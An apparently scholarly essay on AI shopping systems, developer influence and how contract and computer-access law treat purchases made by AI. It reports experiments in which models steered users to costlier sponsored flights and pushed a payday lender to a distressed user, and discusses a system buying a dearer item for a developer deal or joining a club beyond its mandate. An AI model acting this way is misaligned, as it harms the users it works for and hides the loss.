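Developers also influence a system that supposedly acts for its user. Lee (2025), in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals*, calls them "shadow principals" because their influence is persistent and partly hidden. It comes from training and from the developer's standing instructions, though the user's instructions matter too. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* gives the example of a shopping system that a developer sets up to favour retailers who share their revenue. Lee is mainly concerned that agency law doesn't have adequate tools to deal with this influence, but the practical problem exists whatever the law requires.

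Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, apply the economic model of a principal and a self-interested agent to AI systems. A homeowner knows that an estate agent wants the commission, but the user of an AI system may not know whether its developer, a platform or an advertiser has shaped its choices, and may wrongly believe that they alone control it. Stocker and Lehr expect that as people visit websites less, some advertising money will move from those sites into the development of AI systems.

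If they are right, companies gain some of the control that the user gives up and exercise it through the technology, which the reversal claim leaves out.

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, tested how readily models follow instructions to favour sponsors. In one experiment, a model acted as a travel site's assistant and chose between a sponsored flight and a much cheaper one. According to the marketing firm Goodie's summary of the results, 18 of 23 models recommended the expensive flight more than half the time, even though the instructions only gently suggested favouring sponsors. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%.

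Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), in *Just Ask for a Table*, repeated the experiment in May 2026 with ten open models and two older ones from OpenAI. The sponsored flight cost $1,200 to $1,500, and the alternative cost $500 to $700 on a similar schedule. The open models recommended the sponsored flight 46.9% of the time on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the rate fell to 1.0% for the open models and from 53.0% to zero for the OpenAI models.

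Comparing prices is an easy and very effective defence, at least for users who know about it. The models only gave advice in these experiments, so it isn't clear how well this would protect someone who lets a system buy unattended. Comparing prices also can't resolve every conflict of interest. When a user described being in financial distress, both OpenAI models promoted a sponsoring payday lender in all 200 trials.

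These experiments measure what models do when a developer tells them to favour sponsors, but they don't show whether developers give such instructions. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (2026) finds that the first advertisements in AI assistants generally carry clear labels. In ChatGPT, for instance, the advertisements appear below the answer. But a label doesn't help a user who is asleep when the system makes a purchase, because that user sees only the confirmation email.

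A system steered by commissions can still be better for the user than no system. In the earlier model of formal and real authority, an inattentive user could expect 78.4% of the best possible result when the system's favourite package was worth 80% as much to them as their own favourite. If commissions reduced that 80% to 50%, the user could still expect 0.1 + 0.855 × 0.5, or about 53% of the best possible result, compared with 10% without the system. This user would be right to keep using the system, but might never find out how much they lost through the steering.

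### Users with stronger and weaker systems

As people delegate more, they compete with each other through their systems. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) describes this as a new source of inequality. Losing a few dollars on each purchase would add up over a lifetime, and *Project Deal* suggests that the people losing the money may not realise it. Stocker and Lehr warn of an arms race that favours those with more computing power, data and skill. Much of the spending on such a race would be wasted, because better haggling on both sides shifts money between buyers and sellers without improving the goods.

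The evidence for a large gap is mixed so far. The price difference in *Project Deal* was large relative to the price of the goods, but Liang and Xu found that a more capable model doesn't reliably win against another company's model. Their results suggest that the greater danger for someone with a weak system is the occasional disastrous contract. Simply checking that a deal makes sense for the user could prevent many such contracts.

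*The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) discusses two other remedies: a basic service for everyone, and credentials that let systems deal only with others of similar ability. It also points out that online platforms already have great power over their users, and that AI systems could reduce it. A shopper today has much less power than a large retailer and usually can't bargain with it at all.

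Delegation might help people who hate haggling, because a shy person with a good model may do about as well as a pushy one. In *Project Deal*, one participant asked his system to be nice because the others were his colleagues, while another told his to "negotiate hard and lowball at first". Aggressive instructions had no statistically significant effect on the chance of a sale or, after accounting for asking prices, on what people paid or received. Anthropic notes some tension with a 2025 study by Imas, Lee and Misra, in which results did depend on who wrote the instructions.

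*Project Deal* had no market in which people bargained for themselves, so it can't show how much a poor negotiator gains by delegating. But someone who always pays the asking price might do better even with Haiku, which asked whether the $10 price of a spray-painted jack-o'-lantern was negotiable.

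## How a contract forms when no person reads it

Even a well-negotiated deal is worth little unless it is a contract. Lawyers usually define a contract as an agreement, and older judgments require a "meeting of the minds". But when the system booked the holiday, the user was busy with something else, and the travel site's software took the order and sent the confirmation. No person knew about the $2,700 contract until the user opened the email.

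People have bought things from machines for over a century and have long signed contracts without reading them, so courts have rules for both. The newer problem with AI systems is that the buyer's machine also picks the terms.

### What the travel site could reasonably believe

The objective test of agreement largely explains how a contract can form when no person reads it. The test looks at how the customer's conduct appeared to the travel site, so the two parties don't need to share an actual intention. A customer who ticks "I agree" above forty pages of terms is generally bound by them, because ticking the box normally signals consent and the site can't know who read the terms.

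The test also works when one side is a machine. In *Thornton v Shoe Lane Parking*, an English case reported in 1971, a driver took a ticket from an automatic machine at the entrance to a car park and later suffered an injury there. Lord Denning reasoned that the company made its offer by holding the machine out as ready for customers, and that the driver accepted by driving in. Nobody at the company had to know that Thornton existed. (He still won. The company relied on a notice inside that excluded liability for injuries, and the court held that it had done too little, too late, to bring such an unusual condition to his attention.)

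By this reasoning, the holiday package is an easy case, since customers normally show that they want one by filling in the form and paying.

The car park company, however, had settled every term of its offer before it switched the machine on, while the user of the AI system had thought about only two terms, the holiday and the price. This doesn't matter under the test as long as the site has no way of knowing it. But a seller infers consent from a ticked box because the customer either read the terms or had the chance to. That inference makes sense only if the customer was looking at the page.

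If the site knows that it is dealing with an AI system, perhaps because the system identifies itself through a scheme like Visa's, it can reasonably believe that somebody authorised some purchase. It has much less reason to think that this person wanted to join a discount club. Oddly, this means that a site that can't tell software from people has the simpler argument. A site that recognises AI systems would be wise to also ask for evidence of the user's limits.

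### The statutes

Legislators have mostly dealt with a narrower problem, the objection that there can't be a contract because no human being looked at it.

In the United States, the main text is the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act of 1999, a model statute for the states. According to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*, every state except New York has adopted it, as has the District of Columbia. It defines an electronic agent as a computer program or other automated means that someone uses independently to start an action or respond to electronic records, without review or action by an individual. An agentic AI system fits this definition comfortably. (The term doesn't make the program a legal agent, which is a separate question.)

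Section 14, in the version on the Massachusetts Legislature's *Section 14* page, lets the electronic agents of two parties form a contract "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did or the resulting terms. A person and an electronic agent can also form one, for example when the person freely does something that they have reason to know will complete the deal. The uniform text adds that ordinary law determines the terms. So section 14 allows the booking to be a contract, but the same rules that would apply to a paper form determine whether it includes the club.

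In their official commentary, the drafters say the missing intention "flows from the programing and use of the machine". They give the example of a carmaker whose computer orders parts from a supplier's computer within limits that both firms have programmed. The explanation is convincing in that case because people at the carmaker chose the part and the range of acceptable orders. The drafters described an electronic agent as a tool with no will of its own. They also foresaw that artificial intelligence might one day let programs act "autonomously, and not just automatically", and left courts to interpret the definition of that term accordingly.

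Under the federal E-SIGN Act of 2000, a court may not refuse to enforce a contract in interstate or foreign commerce solely because electronic agents helped to form it, so long as their action is "legally attributable to the person to be bound". TinyFish, a web-automation company, points out that the Act doesn't explain what makes an action attributable.

Under section 9 of the uniform state act, an electronic record is attributable to a person if it was that person's act, which the other side may prove in any manner. The drafters explained that the law should ascribe a record to the person operating or programming the machine, not to the machine. In 1999, the same firm often did both. With a shopping system, the user operates it and the developer programmed it, so the explanation could apply to either.

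Article 12 of UNCITRAL's *United Nations Convention on the Use of Electronic Communications in International Contracts* (2005) contains a similar rule on formation. The treaty came into force in March 2013. UNCITRAL, the UN's commission on international trade law, lists 21 parties, including Singapore, the Philippines and, since May 2026, Iran. China has signed but not ratified it, and neither the United States nor any EU member is a party. The treaty excludes contracts for personal, family or household purposes, so it would not apply to a family holiday.

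The most detailed text is the Model Law on Automated Contracting, which UNCITRAL adopted in July 2024 and published with a guide for legislators (UNCITRAL, 2025). The law expressly covers "non-deterministic" systems, which can produce different outputs from the same input, as language models do. Under Article 5, a court may not deny a contract validity merely because no person reviewed its formation or intervened in it. This applies whether a system deals with a person or with another system, and even if a third party runs the system.

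Under Article 7, if the parties have agreed on a procedure for deciding whose action it was, that procedure applies. Otherwise the action belongs to the person who uses the system to carry it out, even if the outcome was unexpected. To identify this person, a court would look for the strongest link to the action, considering who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, what kind of contract it was and what the parties usually do. The person doesn't have to know about each operation.

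For the holiday, most of these factors point to the user, who started the system and gets the trip. Control over the settings points partly to the developer. Unlike earlier UNCITRAL texts, the Model Law assumes that people often use systems that someone else designed and operates, and it preserves any claim the user has against that party. Attribution only identifies the person behind an action, and other rules determine who pays if the action was a mistake.

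UNCITRAL's drafters rejected the vocabulary of the reversal claim. They avoided the word "autonomous" and wrote of a system's "actions" instead of its "decisions", so as not to imply that it had a will of its own. They chose these words to arrange legal responsibility, and the choice doesn't settle who in fact selected the hotel.

A model law has no force until a legislature enacts it. UNCITRAL's September 2026 overview of enactments has no column for this one (UNCITRAL, 2026), and its annual report for 2025 lists enactments of three other model laws but none of this one (UNCITRAL, 2026). A country may have used parts of it without reporting that. The Commonwealth has also produced a template to help its members adopt the newer UNCITRAL texts, according to Slaw's *Commonwealth Model Law on Digital Trade*. Slow success has a precedent in UNCITRAL's 1996 model law on electronic commerce. By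 UNCITRAL's count, 88 states now have laws based on or influenced by it.

| Text | Status in late 2026 | Could it apply to the holiday? |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (1999) | Law in 49 US states and the District of Columbia | Yes |
| E-SIGN Act (2000) | US federal law | Yes, though a state's version of the uniform act can take its place |
| UN convention (2005) | In force in 21 states | No, because it excludes household purchases |
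| Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) | No enactment recorded by UNCITRAL | Only where a legislature enacts it |

Under the federal act, the convention and the Model Law, a court may not reject a contract *solely* because a machine was involved. It can still reject the contract, or one of its terms, for another reason, such as fraud or a missing disclosure. The user therefore can't get out of the holiday booking just by proving that they were asleep, and the travel site needs more than these texts to win the $120.

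### Why the user is bound

The statutes remove an objection without really explaining why a contract should bind a user who never saw it. There are three common explanations, and each fits the holiday package and the membership to different degrees.

The simplest explanation is that the system transmits the user's will, as a telephone or a messenger does. This would be entirely right if the user had written "book package 4417, $2,700, no refunds" and the system had filled in the form, but the actual instruction contained much less. One could reply that the user wanted the package in the same way that a diner who orders the dish of the day wants the fish, even without knowing that it will be fish. That seems fair, but it makes the user's will so general that "transmits" is hardly the right word. For the membership, the explanation fails completely, because the user had no wish about discount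 clubs for the system to transmit.

UNCITRAL's drafters also faced this difficulty. They considered a rule that would determine the user's state of mind from the system's design and the circumstances in which someone put it into operation, but left the matter to judges because the legal requirements and the situations vary too much.

A second explanation is that the user accepted the risk by deploying the system. The user gets the benefit of delegation and could have set tighter limits, whereas the site could only respond to the order it received. UNCITRAL starts from a version of this principle, under which a party that uses an automated system in its trade bears the risk of the output. The principle easily covers the hotel the user had never heard of.

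This reasoning covers the membership, but it would also cover a much larger purchase, such as a timeshare. It therefore needs a limit from somewhere else, such as a rule for cases where the other side should have realised that something was wrong. It also justifies making someone pay without showing that they agreed, just as a dog's owner may have to pay for a bite without having agreed to it. The travel site also helped to create the risk by putting the club in the path to the payment page. UNCITRAL's principle is about trade, where firms can negotiate over such risks and insure against them, so it is less persuasive for a family using a phone.

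The third explanation is that the user gave general assent in advance. The American legal scholar Karl Llewellyn proposed something similar for printed forms in 1960. He argued that a customer who signs a form agrees specifically to the few terms the parties discussed, such as the price, and gives blanket assent to the rest, as long as they aren't unreasonable and don't undercut the discussed terms.

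The user's instruction can stand in for the discussed terms. The package is a holiday costing less than $3,000, so the specific assent covers it. Cheap packages are often non-refundable, so blanket assent probably covers that term as well. The membership is a separate product that renews until someone stops it, and by the third year it takes the total above $3,000. It is hard to see how an instruction about one holiday could amount to assent to the membership.

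The answer would be less clear if joining the club had lowered the price. Suppose non-members paid $2,950 for the same package, while the user paid $2,820 including one year's membership. Joining would save the user $130 if they cancelled before the renewal, so it would be a sensible way to carry out the instruction, and one could argue that the user had agreed to the first year. The argument for the renewals is weaker, because after three years the user would have paid $110 more than a non-member.

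Assent in advance is the best of the three explanations for the package, but the travel site can't see the user's instruction. If the user's private limits always controlled the contract, a seller could lose a sale because of an instruction it had no chance to read. The objective test avoids this by protecting what the seller could reasonably believe. A recorded mandate lets the seller check the user's limits, and a seller that has checked them can hardly claim it relied on there being none.

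People can also give advance assent directly to the other side. UNCITRAL mentions doing this through a framework contract between the parties or through the rules of a platform that both have joined. If the user opened an account with the travel site and personally accepted a clause that all orders from the account count as theirs, the site has a good argument for attributing the system's orders to the user. But if the system accepted that clause during checkout, the site would first have to show, without relying on the clause, that the system's click counts as the user's.

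So the user is bound to the package mainly because they agreed to something like it. If they are also bound to the membership, it is because of how things looked to the travel site and the risk the user took. The membership is the part of the booking that best supports the reversal claim, because a person may owe money under a term that nobody on their side chose. Even then, the law creates the obligation in order to protect the seller, and a legislature could change the rule without any change to the software.

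### Terms that a person is supposed to see

Many legal rules require more than a click from the customer. The seller must also draw certain terms to the customer's attention, and these rules are usually designed for a person who can see the terms.

In *Interfoto v Stiletto*, an English case from 1987, an advertising agency borrowed 47 photographic transparencies from a picture library and returned them late. The delivery note set a late fee of £5 per transparency per day, and the library billed the agency £3,783.50. The Court of Appeal held that the library could not rely on such an onerous term because it had not fairly brought it to the agency's attention, and allowed only £3.50 per transparency per week. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, an American summary of the law, proposes a related rule for standard forms. Under this rule, a term is not part of the contract if the seller has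 reason to believe that the customer would not have agreed if they had known about it. Many American courts apply this rule sparingly.

Online, notice often depends on the layout of the page. In *Specht v. Netscape* (2002), people downloaded free software by pressing a button, and the only mention of licence terms was further down the page. The court held that pressing the button didn't show agreement to those terms, because a reasonable person would not have known they were there.

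None of this applies directly to an AI system. If the harness passes the page's underlying text to the model, the bottom of the page is as available as the top. If the model receives a picture of the screen, the terms may be missing. Even when they are present, large red letters don't guarantee that the model will give a term more weight. In the mock shop that Allouah and colleagues built, a product's row strongly affected what the models chose.

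The Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act, a 1999 American model statute mainly for software licences, treats a term addressed to an electronic agent as conspicuous if a "reasonably configured electronic agent" could take it into account without a person reviewing it. Only Virginia and Maryland enacted it, and it wouldn't cover a holiday booking, but its test is still the clearest available attempt to define notice to a machine.

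At the time, the test would have encouraged sellers to put important terms in a fixed format that simple programs could process. Language models can process ordinary prose, so today a seller could argue that a renewal clause in paragraph 14 of the terms was conspicuous to any decent system, which would make it far too easy for sellers to give notice. The test also relies on somebody configuring the system, but most users accept what the developer provides. A better version might require sellers to put the renewal price and cancellation method in a standard field of the order, where a fixed rule in the harness could check them.

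Consumer statutes are harder to adapt because they name the person who must consent. The US Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act of 2010 covers subscriptions that continue until the customer cancels, such as the discount club's. The seller must clearly disclose the material terms before taking billing details and obtain the consumer's express informed consent before charging. In the European Union, the Consumer Rights Directive requires the consumer's express consent to any extra payment on top of the main price, and a trader who relied on a pre-ticked box must refund the extra payment.

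A seller could argue that a system's click counts as the consumer's informed consent. On this argument, the user chose to have software do the reading, as a busy executive has an assistant do it, and a model that processes all forty pages has more information about the terms than almost any human customer. The argument has some merit, because a rule that counted only human reading would protect people who mostly don't read the terms.

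But these statutes are meant to put a decision in front of the person who will pay. The information reached only the system, so this user had no decision to make until the email arrived. The seller would have a stronger argument if the user had told the system what to do about subscriptions. Without such an instruction, little in the user's conduct could count as express or informed consent, and the better view is probably that the site needs the person's own consent to the membership.

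The electronic-contracting statutes don't get in the way of this result. As the enacted text on govinfo shows, the E-SIGN Act leaves other legal duties alone, apart from requirements that a document be on paper or carry a handwritten signature. It even has a test of its own for some disclosures. If a law requires a seller to give a consumer information in writing, the seller may do so electronically only after the consumer has agreed to this in a way that reasonably demonstrates that they can open the format. A system that opens a file successfully proves little about the person. (Failing this test doesn't by itself invalidate the contract.)

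UNCITRAL considered adding a disclosure rule to the Model Law but decided against it, to avoid creating separate requirements for contracts made by machines. The Model Law preserves existing duties, and under article 10 a party cannot excuse a breach of the law merely because it used an automated system. A travel site that is required to give its customers a clear notice must therefore do so even when its software handles the whole sale.

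Sellers can comply fairly simply by completing the holiday sale and asking the user separately about the membership. This would interrupt people only for the terms they are least likely to expect, but it would also sell fewer memberships.

### Systems on both sides

When software handles both the buying and the selling, no person forms a reasonable belief about what the messages mean. Courts can still apply the objective test afterwards by asking how a reasonable seller would have understood them. A good record of the exchange helps, but some messages will be ambiguous even in a complete record.

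Suppose the travel site's system writes that it "could do" the package for $2,650 with breakfast, and the user's system replies that this "sounds great." If people had written these messages, a court might treat the first as an offer or as a step in the negotiation, depending on the context. But a model trained to be agreeable may generate "sounds great" in reply to nearly anything. The parties can avoid this uncertainty by agreeing that chat messages are not binding and that a contract forms only when the buyer's system returns a signed order. Payment protocols such as AP2 make this practical because they already separate the conversation from the signed records.

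Firms have used computers to make contracts with each other for decades through electronic data interchange, in which they exchange orders in a fixed format. They normally sign a framework contract first, so people have read the important terms once, and the computers fill in quantities and dates. UNCITRAL notes that automated contracting has mainly involved routine, low-risk deals and deals under framework contracts, but it expects more dealings without one. When two automated shopping systems deal with each other for the first time, there is no earlier human agreement to rely on.

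The two sides' standard terms may also conflict. For example, a firm's system might order 500 staplers, and the supplier's system might confirm the order but add a monthly repeat delivery. In American states, section 2-207 of the Uniform Commercial Code covers such conflicts in sales of goods. Between merchants, an extra term in a confirmation becomes part of the contract unless the buyer's order ruled out additions, the buyer objects within a reasonable time, or the term materially alters the deal. The official commentary describes a material alteration as one that would cause surprise or hardship "without express awareness by the other party". Adding monthly deliveries to a single order is surely a material alteration, so the contract covers only one delivery.

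Now suppose the firm's system replies "confirmed". The reply appears to accept the repeat deliveries, so the supplier no longer has to rely on the firm's silence. Nobody at the firm knows about the term, but under section 14 a contract can form without their knowledge. The firm may well have a subscription, unless the supplier had reason to know that the reply was a mistake. The firm could protect itself with a fixed rule that blocks any reply to a changed order until a person has seen the change.

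Automation on both sides also weakens one reason for holding buyers to what they appeared to agree to. Courts protect a seller's reasonable belief that the buyer agreed partly because the seller may act on it. A hotel that held a room for the user may have turned away another guest, but a discount club that added a database entry five minutes ago has done little in reliance on the apparent agreement.

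## Whose act it is in law

The statutes on electronic contracts let software make a contract, but they don't settle the software's legal status. If a system buys a holiday for a user, a court could say that the user bought it with a tool. It could also treat the system like a legal agent and ask whether the system stayed within its authority. If legislators changed the law, a court could treat the system as a party to the contract in its own right.

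Whether the AI system counts as a tool or an agent matters little for the holiday package, since the user asked for one. It matters more for the discount club, because the law treats a tool that goes wrong differently from an agent who disobeys.

### The system as a tool

The *Restatement (Third) of Agency* treats a computer program as an instrumentality of the person who uses it, even when the program does something nobody anticipated. Deborah DeMott, the law professor who led the *Restatement*'s drafting, took the same view of AI systems in 2026. Agency requires two consenting persons, and software isn't a person.

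Tech Policy Press's *When an AI Agent Says 'I Agree,' Who's Consenting?* similarly says that under European law an AI system has no will of its own and is only a means of expressing someone else's. But the article adds that the system's act binds the principal only within the authority granted. That is a rule about agents and doesn't fit a tool. If a firm's fax machine sends an order for 500 staplers instead of 50, the firm can't argue that the machine had no authority to order so many. It can only argue that the order was a mistake, and perhaps that the supplier should have noticed.

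A strict version of the tool view is harsh on the user. Joining the discount club counts as the user's own act, and the user can get out of the membership only under the general rules on mistake, notice and consumer consent.

The same strictness is useful when a company tries to deny responsibility for its software. A small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided *Moffatt v. Air Canada* in 2024. Jake Moffatt had to fly after his grandmother died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of buying his ticket. The real policy, on a page the chatbot linked to, didn't allow applications after the trip. Air Canada refused the refund and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal called this a remarkable submission, held the airline responsible for everything on its website and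 awarded C$650.88 in damages.

The Air Canada decision doesn't bind other courts, and the chatbot in that case only gave information. It was also easy to tell whose chatbot it was, because Air Canada had put it on its own website for its own customers. A shopping system has a user who starts it and a developer who built it and may still be running it, so calling the system a tool leaves open whether it is the user's tool or the developer's.

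Apparent authority is the part of agency law hardest to rule out for software, because it depends little on the agent's own consent. If a firm tells its suppliers to honour any order from its purchasing system, they can rely on that statement, just as they could if it were about a purchasing manager's orders. A defender of the tool view can reply that the objective test already gives the same result by treating the order as the firm's own. That seems right in most cases, and the two sides then disagree mainly about vocabulary.

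### Agency law as a guide

Some scholars accept that an AI system isn't a legal agent but think agency law is still the best source of ideas about it. Kolt (2026) uses agency law to identify three problems: the system may have information that the user lacks, it has discretion, and it may not be loyal.

Riedl and Desai illustrate the loyalty problem with a user who wants an item for less than $500. The system finds it at $425 and at $450, and buys the more expensive one because its developer has a deal with that seller. Comparing the system to a human agent exposes the wrong, because an agent who did this would have breached the duty of loyalty. Checking the system's authority would not expose it, because the purchase is within the user's limit. Treating the system as a tool also helps little, since nobody expects loyalty from a tool.

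It leaves open who should be responsible for the wrong. Kolt warns that the usual remedies for disloyal agents (incentives, monitoring and enforcement) may not work on systems that make decisions nobody can interpret, at great speed and scale. Kolt therefore wants new technical and legal infrastructure based on inclusivity, visibility and liability. Lee, who worries about developers' hidden influence, would keep the tools of agency law but adapt them.

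Desai and Riedl (2026) are more optimistic about the technology. They argue that ordinary software engineering already deals with several of agency law's concerns, in ways "arguably stronger" than the law's discipline of a human agent. They point particularly to the client-server design, in which one program sends requests to another computer. A payment server can refuse any request above $3,000, for example, while the law can usually only make a human assistant repay the money afterwards. This works well for limits that somebody can write down in advance. It wouldn't stop the $450 purchase, because both prices are within the limit.

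In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay respond to the objection that software has no intentions. They point out that courts infer intent from conduct, impute it from one party to another and sometimes treat a fiction as fact, so legal intent has never simply described what is in someone's mind. Gervais and Nay would therefore treat AI systems as "non-personal agents" and attribute their conduct to identifiable human principals, using agency law and the rule that makes employers liable for what employees do in their jobs.

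This approach appeals to the user because a system can exceed its authority, as it arguably did by joining the club. But unless the travel site could show apparent authority, it would be worse off than if it had dealt with a human assistant. A human agent who claims a power to bind someone but doesn't have it is generally liable to the counterparty for the resulting loss. The software has no money, so if the user isn't bound, the site has nobody to claim from except perhaps the developer.

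### Legal status for the system

One way to fill this gap is to give the system, or an entity it controls, legal status and some assets. The travel site could then claim its $120 from the system's funds or insurance. Legal status might also help when a task passes through several systems and nobody can say whose instruction led to the purchase.

In 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider giving the most sophisticated autonomous robots the status of "electronic persons", which would make them responsible for damage they caused. More than 150 experts objected in an open letter the following year, and the Commission didn't adopt the idea. In the United States, Utah passed a law in 2024 that forbids its public bodies from recognising AI as a legal person.

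The American legal scholar Shawn Bayern has argued that existing company law may offer a way round such bans. Someone sets up a limited liability company, writes an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever the software determines, and then leaves, so the company has no members. The software still has no legal status, but it controls an entity that can own property and sign contracts. It's doubtful how long this would last, because under the uniform act on which many states base their law, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without members.

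A developer could put $100 into such an entity and leave it to face claims for thousands. Requiring the entity to hold a minimum level of capital or insurance would reduce that risk, but a legislature could also require developers to carry insurance themselves, without creating a new kind of legal person. Fines and damages are also meant to influence whoever pays them, and taking money from a program's account has no such effect unless a person loses money as a result.

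Rajagopalan, who argues for an alternative to personhood, makes a historical comparison that I find hard to get around.

Older non-human legal persons always acted through identifiable human beings. A company acts through its directors and employees. New Zealand's Whanganui River has been a legal person since 2017, and two appointed people speak for it. Personhood let people act in the river's name, which nobody could do before. AI systems can already act without any legal status. A shopping system can place an order on a travel site, but the site lacks someone who must answer for that order. This is a reason to identify the responsible people more clearly, which doesn't obviously require making the system a legal person.

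The table compares the three approaches for the $120 membership, leaving aside consumer law.

| | Tool | Agency law by analogy | Legal status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who joined the club? | The user | The user, if the system had actual or apparent authority | The user, if the system had authority; otherwise perhaps the system itself |
| What can the user argue? | Mistake or lack of notice | Also that the system exceeded its authority | The same |
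| Whom can the site claim from if the user isn't bound? | Perhaps the developer | Perhaps the developer | The system's own funds or insurance |

### The dispute between Amazon and Perplexity

The leading American ruling on who acts when an AI system acts is *Amazon v. Perplexity*, which concerns the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking, rather than a contract. According to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026), the Ninth Circuit became the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to agentic AI when it decided the case.

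Perplexity, an AI company, makes a web browser called Comet with an optional feature, the Assistant, that can shop for the user. Before Comet's release, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products could not use the Amazon store, but Perplexity carried on. According to IAPP's *Amazon-Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability*, Amazon then blocked Comet's digital fingerprint, and Perplexity released an update that bypassed the block. In a letter of October 31, 2025, Amazon (2025) demanded that Perplexity stop disguising Comet as Google's Chrome browser, identify its AI systems and respect Amazon's decisions about them. Amazon sued a few days later.

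The complaint about disguise refers to the user-agent string, a line of text that a browser sends to identify itself to a website. Comet sent the same string as Chrome. Educated Guesswork's *Notes on Amazon v. Perplexity* points out that browsers have long imitated each other in this way, because some sites withhold features from browsers they don't recognise. Chrome's string contains names associated with Firefox and Safari. But Amazon had asked Perplexity to identify the Assistant so that Amazon could tell it from a human customer, and Perplexity declined.

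Both companies had a commercial interest in the suit. Amazon earns money from sponsored products, which a shopping system can ignore. According to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026), Perplexity called the suit an attempt to suppress a competitor that undermined Amazon's advertising and upselling.

### The path of the data

The case turned on which computers communicated with Amazon. When a user asks the Assistant to find an item:

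1. The Assistant takes a screenshot or a copy of the page in the user's browser and sends it to Perplexity's servers.
2. Those servers return an instruction, such as which button to click.
3. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, and the browser sends the resulting request to Amazon.
4. Amazon's reply goes to the user's browser, and the cycle repeats.

The browser is already signed in to the user's account, so Amazon receives what looks like a request from that customer. Perplexity's servers supply the instructions but never contact Amazon. PPC Land's *Perplexity fights back* reports that Amazon's expert conceded there were "no direct requests from Perplexity hosts to Amazon.com".

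Amazon argued that this shouldn't matter. MediaPost's *Perplexity Presses Appeals Court To Scrap Amazon Ban* reports that Amazon compared the users to intermediaries between Perplexity and Amazon's site. On this view, Perplexity was shopping at Amazon through its users' computers.

### The March injunction and the August ruling

To win under the CFAA, Amazon had to show, among other things, that Perplexity intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. On March 9, 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney found "strong evidence" for Amazon and granted a preliminary injunction, which applies while a case continues. The injunction barred Perplexity from using AI systems to access the private parts of Amazon's systems and required it to destroy the data obtained this way. The Ninth Circuit suspended the order during the appeal.

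Judge Chesney relied on *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 Ninth Circuit decision. Power Ventures ran a site that combined people's social media accounts, and it used Facebook accounts with their owners' permission. The court held that this permission was no longer enough once Facebook had told the company to stay away. Judge Chesney applied the same reasoning to shopping, where the customers had given permission but Amazon had not.

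On August 4, the Ninth Circuit vacated the injunction. The CFAA applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which the court read to mean a person, and it described the Assistant as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". The court concluded that the user, as the person using the tool, accessed the site, because the user's browser sent every request and Perplexity's servers never communicated with Amazon's.

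The second step matters most. The opinion, quoted in Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *9th Circuit reverses injunction* (2026), describes the Assistant as relying on "direction from the user and instructions from Perplexity's servers", so both the user and Perplexity were directing the tool. The EFF, a digital rights group that supported Perplexity, explains that the court decided sending instructions was not the kind of control that would count as access by Perplexity.

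According to the law firm Ropes & Gray, the court saw the Assistant as a navigational aid. The comparison fits in that a driver who follows directions from a phone is still the driver. But the driver sees each turn and can ignore it, while the Assistant's user may be doing something else as it clicks.

The court distinguished *Power Ventures* because that company's own systems had caused messages to go out on Facebook, and because the earlier decision had mainly discussed authorisation and assumed access. It also applied the rule of lenity, under which courts read unclear criminal laws in the defendant's favour. The judges feared that Amazon's interpretation could make people criminals merely for using an AI browser. The claim under California's similar but broader statute failed for the same reason.

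The judges also gave little weight to the harm Amazon described, including the risk that the Assistant would not pick the best product or price. Judge Milan Smith wrote that an injunction "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology".

### What the ruling leaves open

The court wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). It limited its holding to "access" under the hacking statutes, on the evidence before it, and expressly left aside tort claims. The ruling was only a prediction that Amazon would probably lose on its claims under those statutes. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* notes that the result might differ if a developer had more control over its system or its servers contacted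 the website directly.

The design of the software therefore matters a great deal:

| Design | Computer that contacts the site | Position under the CFAA after the ruling |
|---|---|---|
| The system works in the user's own browser | The user's | Probably the user's access |
| The developer runs a browser on its own servers and signs in to the user's account | The developer's | Open, and closer to *Power Ventures* |
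| The developer's servers use a connection that the seller provides | The developer's | Little to dispute while the seller permits it |

The first two designs could use the same model, generate the same clicks and buy the same toaster, yet one might be lawful and the other a federal offence. The distinction has a basis in the statute, which regulates access to computers rather than who decides what to buy. But it gives developers a reason to send requests through their customers' machines even where that serves no technical purpose.

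The distinction also works against the most useful kind of delegation. A browser on a laptop generally stops when the laptop is shut, so a system that watches for cheap holidays overnight will usually run on the developer's servers. A court would therefore find it hardest to describe the user as accessing the site when the user is least involved.

Eric Goldman, a law professor who comments on the ruling alongside McCarthy, expects courts to look more closely at what developers do to help their users. At some undefined point, the developer would become the one who acts. He compares the case with *Cablevision*, in which a court held that the customers of a remote video recorder made the copies because they pressed the button. Goldman worries that without a clear dividing line, courts will decide cases inconsistently and litigation will be expensive.

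Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear the case on August 18, according to FindLaw (2026). The court refused on September 10, according to *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (MediaPost, 2026). *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amazon filed an amended complaint on September 21, accusing Perplexity of telling the appeals court something that its own servers contradicted. If Amazon can prove a relevant error in the technical evidence, that could matter a lot, because the holding depends heavily on that evidence.

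### Excluding systems through a site's terms

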